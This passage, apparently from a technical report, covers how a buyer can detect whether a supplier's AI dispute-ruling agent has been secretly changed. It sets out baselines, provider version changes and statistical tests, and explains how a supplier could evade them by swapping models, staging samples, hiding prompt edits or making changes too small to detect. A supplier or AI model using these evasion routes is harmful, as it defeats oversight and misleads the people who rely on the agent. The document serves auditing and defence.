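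Pins also expire, and a long contract may outlast them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized versions and perhaps only two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety or compliance. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and two dated versions of GPT-4o, without stating a reason in its retirement table. The table also lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, about 16 months after the date in the model's name. Even an honest supplier that had pinned this model for a two-year contract would have to replace it. Some developers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI's API also lists known shutdown dates, so a buyer with its own account can learn of a forced change in advance.

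After a model is shut down, Google Cloud typically returns an error for requests to it, whereas xAI may answer them with a newer model, as it did for grok-4-0709.

Much of the service can change even while a pinned model version remains available. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change under a fixed identifier, sometimes with minor effects on behavior. It tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences on a previously stable model. That advice is sensible for a developer who knows its own prompt is unchanged, but a supplier that had just edited its prompt could cite it to the buyer to explain away the difference.

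On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how its service encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. The model identifiers stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. An agent that decides disputes from photographs of damaged crates might have ruled differently after the fix, even if its principal had changed nothing.

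A pin does not cover the system prompt. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but it scheduled that service to end on November 30, 2026 and told them to move the text into their own code, which leaves only the supplier holding its instructions. A supplier that rents GPT-6 Astra cannot fine-tune it, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for that model. The model also does not accept a custom temperature, so the baseline should record that OpenAI controls the temperature.

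### Labels on each response

Responses from a hosted model usually name the model that produced them. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists a modelVersion field, along with a response identifier and the time of the request. The server may omit the model version, in which case Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, fills in "unknown-model-version".

Some services also return a code called system_fingerprint, which Microsoft says represents the configuration the model runs with. If the fingerprint changes but the model name stays the same, the provider has altered something, though the code does not show what changed. According to Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party guide, the code changes with any part of the system, including server settings and infrastructure. A buyer who treated every new fingerprint as a breach would probably raise many false alarms.

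OpenAI gives every request an identifier and lets developers attach one of their own, which it logs. The supplier could agree to attach the number of each dispute, creating a record that the supplier cannot edit. But the record would show only that OpenAI had received a request. The supplier could send every dispute to the announced model, discard the answer and issue a ruling from another model. It can also rewrite the labels before they reach the buyer, so they are most useful for spotting changes by the provider, or by a supplier that forgot to rewrite them.

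### Signed agent descriptions

Agent2Agent is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies find and message each other. Google introduced it in 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. An agent that uses the protocol publishes an agent card, a structured file listing the agent's name, owner, web address, version number, skills and login methods. The owner can add a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since.

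The standard card has no fields for the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, memory policy or permitted changes. The protocol's designers left these out so that agents can cooperate without exposing their internals. The owner also chooses the version number, and the protocol does not require raising it after a prompt edit. An owner could therefore retune its agent and keep publishing the same card with the same valid signature.

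The protocol allows extensions, so the supplier could add the root of its baseline to the card. The card's signature would then cover the root, so a buyer who had saved the card could prove which root the supplier had published. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that commitments should be built into such protocols now, while they are still becoming standards.

### A rule for permitted changes

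The announcement should list the changes that the supplier may make without notice, those that require notice, and those that end the announcement and require a new baseline. If the baseline forbids every change, even an honest supplier will break it with the first security patch, but if it has no rule about changes, the supplier can describe any retuning as maintenance.

O'Hare has worked out a strict version of such a rule for organizations that share a published standard, such as a voltage limit for spacecraft parts, and hold private test results that justify exceptions. Participants cannot submit altered weights, only a short declaration, for example that the model should reject one part above a stated voltage. A neutral body computes the weight change from the declaration. Each change includes the hash of the model it was written for, and the software rejects the change if the hash doesn't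 match, if it alters too many weights, or if it alters any weight by too much. Because the declaration fully determines the change, nobody can hide anything else in it. In O'Hare's pilot, unrestricted edits to the weights could hide thousands of bits of information.

This would be hard to do with a language model. O'Hare's networks are tiny, and the one for the voltage rule has 33 million possible inputs, so a computer can check every one. Nobody can list every dispute a buyer might bring. But O'Hare also found that when the model only encodes a published rule, a plain table of exceptions makes the same decisions. The supplier could keep its exceptions in a table that the buyer can read, with an entry such as "frozen goods: temperature log required", and treat any change to the weights as a new announcement.

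### Staged and vague baselines

The supplier provides most of the baseline and can select it in its own favor. If it chooses the stored sample, an agent that splits evenly only 75 percent of the time needs about 27 rulings to produce 20 even ones, and the supplier can discard the rest. The buyer should therefore write the test disputes itself and collect the rulings through the interface that will handle real disputes. It should submit the test disputes only after the supplier has handed over the hashes of its files, so that the supplier cannot tailor the files to the disputes.

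The supplier could still put a different agent behind the interface while the buyer is collecting its baseline sample. An unusually fair stand-in would do the buyer limited harm, because the real agent's rulings would later look like a change. A biased stand-in is more dangerous, because if it rules unfairly against the buyer in one case out of five, the supplier can keep doing so and still match the baseline. The buyer therefore has to compare the sample with the announcement before signing.

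A matching hash still does not prove that the supplier runs the committed files. Proving that requires attestation or one of the other methods that later sections describe.

A vague announcement is almost impossible to breach, because a supplier that promises only that its agent will be "fair" can defend almost any ruling. Ciliberto and colleagues propose contracts that software enforces by blocking any action the agent cannot prove to be within the terms, though they concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel from photographs, so the parties choose a model and a prompt for this when they sign. The first rating is final, so an agent that asks again gets the same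 answer. The delivery contract could use the same method to decide whether a photograph shows damage, but the model that judges the photographs would need its own baseline.

### A baseline for the delivery contract

In this version, the supplier runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

| Entry | Agreed on March 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise | The agent rules on every dispute over delivery costs. The buyer pays 50 percent. The agent may set another share only if a delivery record or photograph shows that one side caused the loss, and the ruling must cite that evidence. |
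| 1. Weights | The supplier's fine-tuned copy of a named open-weight model, at 16-bit precision. Hash of the weight files in an agreed format. |
| 2. System prompt | 340 words, confidential. Salted hash. |
| 3. Tools | Delivery-record lookup, which returns all carrier messages; photo viewer; calculator. Full descriptions attached. |
| 4. Sampling | Temperature 1, no other limits on token choice, replies of up to 800 tokens. |
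| 5. Memory | None between disputes. The agent sees only the current file. |
| 6. Harness | Version 4.2, with no router. One model handles all of the buyer's disputes. |
| 7. Permitted changes | Without notice: security patches that leave entries 1 to 5 unchanged. With 14 days' notice: other harness updates and changes to tools, with a new root and a rerun of the test disputes. Any change to the weights, prompt, sampling or memory ends this baseline, and the buyer may then leave the contract. |
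| 8. Stored sample | 200 test disputes written by the buyer, with one ruling each, collected February 23–27, after the supplier had handed over the hashes of entries 1 to 7. Result: 180 even splits, 10 rulings tilted toward each side. |
| Root | One value covering entries 1 to 8, printed in the contract and on every ruling. |
| Disclosure | On request, the supplier reveals any entry and its salt within five working days, to an arbitrator in the case of the system prompt. A refusal or mismatch counts as an undisclosed change. |

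Without the disclosure clause, the supplier could make the commitment useless by refusing to open it or claiming to have lost the salt. The buyer should also keep its own copy of the sample and have the supplier sign it, so neither side can later dispute what the agent said.

If the supplier rented its model instead, entry 1 might read "claude-opus-5, requested directly from Anthropic" and require the supplier to forward any retirement notice within two days. Entry 7 would also have to state who pays for a new round of test disputes when the provider retires the model.

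## Testing whether the delegate's outputs have changed

The buyer in the delivery contract can submit test disputes and compare the new rulings with the ones it collected in February. Even an unchanged agent's rulings vary, so the buyer has to judge whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking commercial language models as a problem of this kind.

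The tester assumes that the current distribution of outputs, Q, is the same as the baseline distribution, P, and looks for evidence against this. The tester can sample P from the delegate at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the announced model. Samples from the delegate include the effects of its system prompt and harness, which a copy of the model lacks unless the tester can reproduce them.

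### False alarms, missed changes and AUC

Suppose the buyer knows that the announced agent splits 90 percent of test disputes evenly. It later submits 200 disputes and raises an alarm if 172 or fewer come back as even splits. The false alarm rate, or the chance that an unchanged agent triggers the alarm, is about 4 percent. The buyer will miss a change nearly a third of the time if the agent's true rate has fallen to 85 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time if it has fallen to 80 percent.

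Lowering the cutoff to 165 would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in 1,000, but the buyer would miss a fall to 85 percent about four times in five. Researchers usually fix the false alarm rate, often at 5 percent, and report the test's power, which is the share of real changes it catches at that rate.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", compares tests without choosing a cutoff. The curve plots the share of changes caught against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a changed model looks further from the baseline than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For the buyer's count of even splits and a fall to 85 percent, the AUC is about 0.94. The cutoff of 165 is one point on the same curve, so even a high AUC does not guarantee good detection at a very low false alarm rate.

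### A permutation test by hand

The buyer rarely knows the original distribution exactly, but a permutation test needs only the two samples. Suppose the buyer submitted the same dispute four times in February and four times in June, and counted the words in each ruling.

| Date | Words in each ruling | Average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 198, 205, 212, 220 | 208.75 |
| June | 169, 176, 187, 201 | 183.25 |

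The averages differ by 25.5 words. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and each of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight rulings was equally likely to give the February group. The gap between the averages is at least 25.5 words in four of them: the actual grouping, the grouping that swaps the rulings of 198 and 201 words, and the same two with the dates reversed. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 4/70, or 0.057. This is just above 0.05, so a buyer who accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate would not conclude that the delegate has changed.

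If the shortest February ruling had been 202 words long, only the actual grouping and its reverse would have qualified. The p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029, and the buyer would have flagged a change. With only three rulings from each date, there are 20 groupings, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1, and the test can never flag a change. With large samples, a computer tries perhaps 1,000 random regroupings instead of listing them all.

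The calculation assumes that the rulings are independent. An agent that remembers earlier test disputes would break that assumption, which is another reason for the baseline to rule out memory.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao and colleagues' test compares the full text of replies. It uses a measure of similarity between two replies, called a kernel. Their preferred kernel, based on the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. The test has three steps:

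1. Collect several replies to each of a set of prompts, both at the baseline and now.
2. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two samples.
3. Shuffle the replies between the dates many times, recompute the MMD each time, and see how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

If y and y′ are baseline replies to a prompt, and z and z′ are new replies to the same prompt, the distance is

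MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where k is the kernel and E means the average. The distance is large when replies from the same date resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other date. If a ruling were a single token, "50" or "70", and the probability of "50" fell from 0.9 to 0.75, the terms would be 0.82 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.70, which is 0.045.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts asking a model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, with ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each. They compared models with altered copies of themselves. Some copies were quantized, storing the weights with less numerical precision to save money. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through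 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code rather than encyclopedia text. This helps a counterpart, because a principal who fine-tunes a delegate on one subject will probably shift its answers on others too.

They then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those of Meta's weights, which they ran themselves, and flagged 11 of the 31, for less than $1 per audit. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and notes that the companies did not see the results before publication.

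The Hamming kernel compares replies one position at a time, so it can miss changes in how words are combined. Suppose each of an agent's rulings has two words, naming who pays more and what percentage they pay. Before retuning, half of the rulings are "buyer 60" and half are "supplier 80"; afterward, half are "buyer 80" and half are "supplier 60". Each word appears just as often in each position as before, so the MMD is zero, although the buyer's average share has risen from 40 to 60 percent. Other kernels would detect the difference, but Gao and colleagues found that those kernels needed more replies to detect ordinary changes.

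### Comparing features of the text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, avoid comparing texts directly. They reduce each text to a number, such as its word count or a score for how positive it sounds, and apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the two sets of numbers. If F₁(x) is the share of baseline texts with a value of x or less, and F₂(x) is the same share for the new texts, the statistic is

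D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

taken over all values of x. In the buyer's example, three of the four June rulings had 190 words or fewer and none of the February rulings did, so D is 0.75.

This test needs only finished text. Word count and the proportion of long words separated five OpenAI models as reliably as more elaborate measures. Testing many features at once increases the risk that one will differ by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features.

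The method needs many texts to detect a change that affects few replies. Dima and colleagues mixed the outputs of two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, the word-count test detected a difference of 3 percentage points between mixtures 97 percent of the time, but never detected a difference of 2 points. With 22,000 texts in each sample, it detected a 2-point difference 84 percent of the time but still could not detect a 1-point difference. At 20 disputes a week, the buyer would need more than ten years to collect 11,000 real rulings.

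A changed system prompt can be much easier to detect. Dima and colleagues had a Llama model write 3,000 book reviews with its normal prompt, then repeated this after adding an instruction to ignore the next line, which told the model it was the saddest of all language models. The reviews still looked ordinary, but their average positivity fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test strongly rejected chance as the explanation. A line describing the model as the happiest also lowered the score, to 0.480. The test detected the prompt change, but the shift in score would have been a poor guide to what the new line said.

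### Comparing with a copy of the model

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, assume that the tester can run the announced model itself and see the probability it gives to each token. The procedure is:

1. Send 100 ordinary user questions to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each question from the trusted copy.
3. Score every reply. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A reply made only of the most probable tokens scores zero, and unusual choices raise the score.
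4. Find where the service's reply falls among the copy's 100 replies. If it scores higher than 63 of them, its rank is 0.63. Ties are broken at random.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the service runs the same model.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. With n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, its statistic is

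ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

where r_i is the i-th smallest rank. The value grows as the ranks bunch together, for example because the service chooses unusual words more often than the copy does.

Zhu and colleagues measured how their test performed when a provider answered only a fraction of requests with an altered model. They averaged the test's power over all fractions from zero to 100 percent and called the result an AUC, but it isn't comparable with the AUC described earlier. Their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety restrictions, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for an MMD test given the same number of requests. For a version of Google's Gemma model quantized to 4 bits, their test scored 0.39 and the MMD test scored 0.21. Neither test could reliably detect Gemma or Mistral models quantized to 8 bits, but this seems a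 minor gap for a counterpart, since such slight rounding is unlikely to change many decisions.

This test suits open-weight models because the tester needs the weights. In the delivery contract, the supplier keeps its fine-tuned weights and confidential prompt private. An arbitrator given both could run the test if it also reproduced the tools and settings.

### Tracking log probabilities

A tester who can see logprobs needs far fewer requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method in which the tester sends the same one-letter prompt about ten times on each test date, each time requesting one output token and the logprobs of the most probable candidates. The paper's survey of live endpoints found 37 suspected changes.

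These values fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same, because the server processes each request alongside others and may use different chips. A simple check for equality would therefore raise constant false alarms. Instead, the tester averages the logprob of each token over the requests at each date. With a_i as the baseline average for token i, b_i as the new average, and n as the number of tokens that appear at either date, the statistic is

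S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

If the only tokens are "50" and "70" and the probability of "50" falls from 0.9 to 0.75, then S, the average absolute change in log probability, is about 0.55. A service usually returns log probabilities for only its top 5 to 20 candidate tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. The tester then uses the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher. The tester calculates the p-value with a permutation test, which shuffles whole replies between the dates.

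Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They used it to evaluate three tests on five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. One test compared the share of correct answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

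| Test | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Logprob tracking's lead over the algebra questions in AUC is within the margin of error, but it costs far less. It also detected far smaller changes, such as deleting about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions became reliable only when about a sixteenth were deleted. Model Equality Testing did much worse here than in its original experiments, probably because many TinyChange alterations are very slight.

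All three tests were worst at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. These numbers can change the model in far fewer independent ways than ordinary fine-tuning can, so they can reproduce only part of the full update. In one model, Chauvin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning had moved the effective weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA after one training step, and about 250 times as far after 256 steps.

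Part of the difficulty is that TinyChange trains its variants very lightly. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA, but with training steps 100 times as large, and their test detected the change during the first pass through 500 examples. A supplier may need more than the lightest training to alter its agent's rulings. But TinyChange trains on ordinary conversations, while a supplier would try to change one kind of decision and leave everything else the same. An agent retuned in that way might respond to the letter "x" almost as before.

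### Prompts near a tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents B3IT, a method that achieves much of the sensitivity of logprobs without access to them. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable first token of the reply.

At a very low temperature, a small change to the model won't alter the output if one token leads by a clear margin. But if two tokens tie for the lead, the model picks each about half the time, and a tiny change can make it pick one of them almost every time. At a temperature of 0.001, opening a gap of 0.01 between two tied scores changes the odds from even to about 22,000 to 1.

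Chauvin and colleagues prove that this contrast becomes absolute as the temperature approaches zero, which they call a phase transition. For two tokens, their measure of how much each reply reveals reduces to

δ² p(1 − p) / T²

where δ is the change in the gap between the scores, p is the probability of either token and T is the temperature. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 while T² shrinks, so the measure grows without limit. If one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) falls roughly like exp(−g/T), much faster than T² does, and the measure goes to zero.

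Prompts that leave a model's top tokens tied are easy to find, even though exact ties should be very rare, because models compute scores with limited precision and the scores fluctuate between identical requests. The tester sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most services, finding one takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each whenever it wants to check for a change.

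The simplest check is whether a token appears in one sample but not the other. With only three new replies, this would raise too many false alarms, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare how often each answer appears and average the difference over the five prompts.

A test of B3IT on TinyChange covered nine models and a wider range of changes. Hourly monitoring with B3IT cost $2.20 a year and gave an AUC of 0.9. The best competing method that used only output text, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at about that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

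Next, they looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73 percent of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78 percent with more prompts and special handling for models that reason before answering. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed that one of these was a model replacement. They had no independent confirmation for the other seven, though a changelog entry hinted at an explanation for two.

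B3IT requires control over the temperature and access to the first token the model produces. Its search failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the reasoning before the answer. The method would also lose most of its advantage on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature.

### When the counterpart sees only finished messages

Most of these tests were designed for direct access to a model, but the buyer in the delivery contract deals with an agent. The agent's harness adds a system prompt to each dispute, may call the model several times, and returns only a finished ruling.

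| Test | Access it needs | One comparison | Use in the delivery contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies to repeated prompts | 250 replies | Possible if the buyer repeats its test disputes |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on text features | Any finished text | Thousands of texts for subtle changes | Possible, but slow |
| Rank-based uniformity | Replies, plus the announced model's weights | 100 replies, plus 10,000 from the copy | Only for an arbitrator who holds the weights and prompt |
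| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of the first token | About 10 one-token replies | Impossible unless the interface returns logprobs |
| Border inputs | The first token, at a temperature near zero | 15 one-token replies | Impossible, because the agent runs at temperature 1 |

The buyer therefore loses the two cheapest and most sensitive tests. It also can't use Model Equality Testing on its February baseline, which has one ruling on each of 200 disputes, because the method compares replies to the same prompt and needs at least two baseline rulings per dispute. With the same 200 requests, the buyer could have collected eight rulings on each of 25 disputes.

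Other changes can set off the tests without affecting decisions. When Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test rejected it every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each reply, and when the researchers restored it, the rejection rate fell to 21 percent. Logprob tracking can't distinguish a new model from a new server. If the supplier updated its harness and rulings then began with a different greeting, the MMD test could raise an alarm even though every buyer's share stayed the same.

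A test can also miss a change that matters, which is worse for the buyer. Suppose the supplier retunes its agent to make the buyer pay the whole cost in one dispute out of ten, but keeps the writing style the same. The altered figure is a few characters in a ruling of perhaps 1,000, so random variation in the rest of the text can easily hide it. The buyer can avoid this by extracting its share of the cost from each ruling and testing only that number. Gao and colleagues note that a tester can choose a kernel to suit the question, for example one that registers only whether an answer is correct.

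In the February sample, 10 of 200 rulings tilted against the buyer. Rerunning the same 200 disputes after this retuning would produce about 29. If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would arise fewer than three times in 1,000. One round of test disputes would therefore probably expose the scheme, provided the agent handles them like real ones.

The buyer can also borrow the idea behind border inputs by including disputes that the announced agent decides either way about half the time. At a fixed temperature, the formula for two tied tokens depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly balanced dispute and 0.09 for one that the agent decides the same way 90 percent of the time. If retuning shifts the agent's scores by a similar amount in both, the buyer needs about a third as many rulings on the balanced dispute to detect the change. The buyer would also need some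 clear-cut disputes, in case the supplier changed only how the agent decides those.

### Testing which tools an agent chooses

When a model calls a tool, some agent services return only the call and no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these calls. It gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and asks it to schedule a meeting without saying which to use. Models differ consistently in which tool they pick. The test, which costs less than $1, runs each of 20 such situations 50 times, records how often the model picks each tool, and applies a permutation test to the differences.

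The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. The researchers then varied only the system message on five unchanged models. Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five when the message was a single space. Across three messages of different lengths, it rejected the unchanged model in 10 of 15 trials, the rank-based test in 8, and the tool-choice test in only 1.

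Wang and colleagues count these rejections as errors because they want to know which model is answering. For the buyer, a new system prompt breaches the baseline even if the weights are the same. The supplier can change its agent's behavior by telling it to treat claims without photographs as unproven, and a test that largely ignores small prompt changes could easily miss this. The tool-choice test is therefore better at detecting a swapped model than at showing that the announced agent is unchanged. It also requires the tester to supply the model's tools, which the supplier's interface would not normally allow.

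Wang and colleagues also use a much simpler clue to hidden prompts, the input token count that many services report. If the count is higher than the tester's own text and the standard formatting can explain, somebody has added text. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44 percent gave counts that differed from what the model's official format would produce. If the supplier's interface passed on these counts, the buyer could submit the same dispute in February and June and compare the counts. An added sentence about photographs would raise the count by perhaps ten tokens. The supplier could hide the edit by deleting a sentence of the same length or reporting a false count.

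## How long a change of a given size can stay hidden

A two-sample test limits false alarms for a single comparison, but the buyer in the delivery contract receives about 20 new rulings a week and will want to check them regularly. Each extra check adds another chance of flagging an agent that hasn't changed.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

If the buyer tests each week's rulings separately and accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate each time, an unchanged agent would set off at least one alarm in a year with probability 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 percent. Pooling all the rulings to date lowers this probability because each check mostly reuses old data, but false alarms still build up. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1969 calculation that a 5 percent test has a false alarm rate of 14.2 percent after five equally spaced checks, 37.4 percent after 100 and 53.0 percent after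 1,000. A two-year contract has 104 weekly checks, so more than a third of honest suppliers would face at least one false alarm.

Repeatedly checking a model for changes can cause false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way to monitor a language model that grades other systems. The method reruns a test at the 5 percent significance level on a moving window whenever a new score arrives, and it raised an alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Repeated checks can also make a changed model look safe. In a simulation in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a tester who recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five samples wrongly certified 33 percent of updates as staying within a declared limit, when the intended rate was 5 percent.

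One remedy is a stricter threshold for each check. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten checks raise a 5 percent false-alarm rate to nearly 20 percent, and that a threshold of 1.07 percent per check brings it back to 5. This requires the buyer to fix the number of checks in advance. More flexible versions let the number and timing vary, as long as the data do not influence when the buyer checks. A buyer who has just received a suspicious ruling will want to check immediately, which breaks that condition.

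### The sequential probability ratio test

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every observation and stop at any time. The best-known one is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald described in a restricted wartime report in 1943 and published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The buyer can apply it to one fact about each ruling, whether the buyer has to pay more than half. A ruling is "fair" here if the buyer pays half or less. In the February sample, 190 of the 200 rulings were fair, counting the ten that tilted toward the buyer. If the supplier retunes the agent to charge the buyer the whole cost in one dispute out of ten, the share of fair rulings falls from 95 percent to about 85. The test then runs as follows:

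1. Choose α, the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. The buyer chooses 0.01.
2. Write down the announced behavior, P (95 percent fair), and the suspected behavior, Q (85 percent fair).
3. Start a running ratio at 1.
4. After each ruling, multiply the ratio by the probability of that ruling under Q divided by its probability under P. A fair ruling multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. An unfair one multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, or 3.
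5. Raise an alarm if the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100. Otherwise, wait for the next ruling.

Wald's original test also has a lower threshold at which the tester accepts P and stops. The buyer leaves out this threshold to keep watching for the whole contract.

In a typical week under the announced agent, one of the 20 rulings is unfair, and the ratio falls by almost two thirds. In a week with three unfair rulings, it rises about fourfold. Starting from 1, four such weeks in a row would take the ratio to 4, 17, 68 and then 276, so the buyer would raise an alarm during the fourth week.

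Checking the ratio constantly does not inflate false alarms, because the ratio has no tendency to grow when the agent is unchanged. The average multiplier under P is 0.95 × 0.895 + 0.05 × 3, which is exactly 1 before rounding. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. If he had more than a 1 percent chance of ever reaching $100, he could stop there and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent however long the buyer watches.

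### The shortest possible detection time

A test that limits false alarms this way needs a minimum amount of evidence before it can detect a change:

E[τ] ≥ ln(1/α) / KL(Q, P)

Here τ is the number of observations before the alarm, and E[τ] is its average when the delegate follows Q. KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

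The sum, taken over all possible observations x, is the average amount in nats that one observation from Q adds to the logarithm of the running ratio. That logarithm starts at 0 and has to reach ln(1/α), so dividing ln(1/α) by the average gives the time. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a general form of the bound for any test that keeps the lifetime false alarm rate at or below α and is certain to detect a change eventually. The observations must be independent draws from the same distribution.

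For a fall from 95 to 85 percent fair rulings, the divergence is

0.85 ln(0.85/0.95) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ 0.070 nats

With α = 0.01, ln(1/α) is 4.605, so detection takes at least about 66 disputes on average, or a little over three weeks. The SPRT comes close to this, with an average of at most 81 disputes. Its likelihood ratio can pass 100 only on an unfair ruling, which triples the ratio, so the overshoot is at most a factor of 3. An individual run can take much longer.

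If fair rulings fall only to 93 percent, the divergence is about 0.0038 nats, and detection takes about 1,220 disputes, or 61 weeks. The change is a fifth as large but takes nearly 19 times as long to detect. For very small changes, halving the size roughly quadruples the time. A fall to 94 percent would take about 4,640 disputes, or four and a half years, to detect, so a two-year contract would probably end before the change was detected.

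The choice of α, the false alarm limit, matters much less. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.001, raises the minimum for the larger change only from 66 disputes to 98.

These figures assume that the supplier retunes the agent when the test begins. If the supplier waits ten weeks, 200 honest rulings will have pushed the logarithm of the ratio down to about −10, and the larger change will take about 210 disputes to detect instead of 66. The usual solution, CUSUM, resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resetting, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the buyer has to choose how rare it should be. At 20 rulings a week, a threshold of 5,200 guarantees an average of at least five years between false alarms. Detecting the larger change then takes about 122 disputes, or six weeks, no matter when the change begins. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds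 similar methods to audits of AI systems to catch failures that emerge partway through.

### What the rest of a ruling adds

A test that records only who paid more than half ignores everything else in the ruling. The divergence between two distributions of full texts is always at least as large as the divergence between the outcomes stated in them, so someone who can compute the probability of every token could detect a change at least as fast. Suppose each ruling is 300 tokens long and retuning shifts the distribution of each token by 0.001 nats on average. The divergence for the whole ruling is then 0.3 nats, and the minimum needed for detection falls to about 15 disputes, less than a week's worth. Random variation in the wording doesn't hide the change, as it can in a test that counts matching characters, because the likelihood ratio weights each token by how much its probability differs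 between the two versions.

Knowing the subject of each dispute can also speed up detection. Suppose the fall to 93 percent comes entirely from frozen goods, which make up a fifth of disputes, and the agent's fair rulings on those fall from 95 to 85 percent. A separate test on frozen goods needs about 66 of those disputes, which takes 16 weeks instead of 61. If the buyer doesn't know which type of goods is affected, it can run a separate test for each of five types and raise each threshold from 100 to 500 to keep the overall false alarm rate at 1 percent. Detection then takes about 22 weeks. Li found a similar effect with simulated failures confined to one topic. With the same amount of checking, separate tests by topic detected a mild failure that a single test on pooled scores never detected.

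### The sequential detection game

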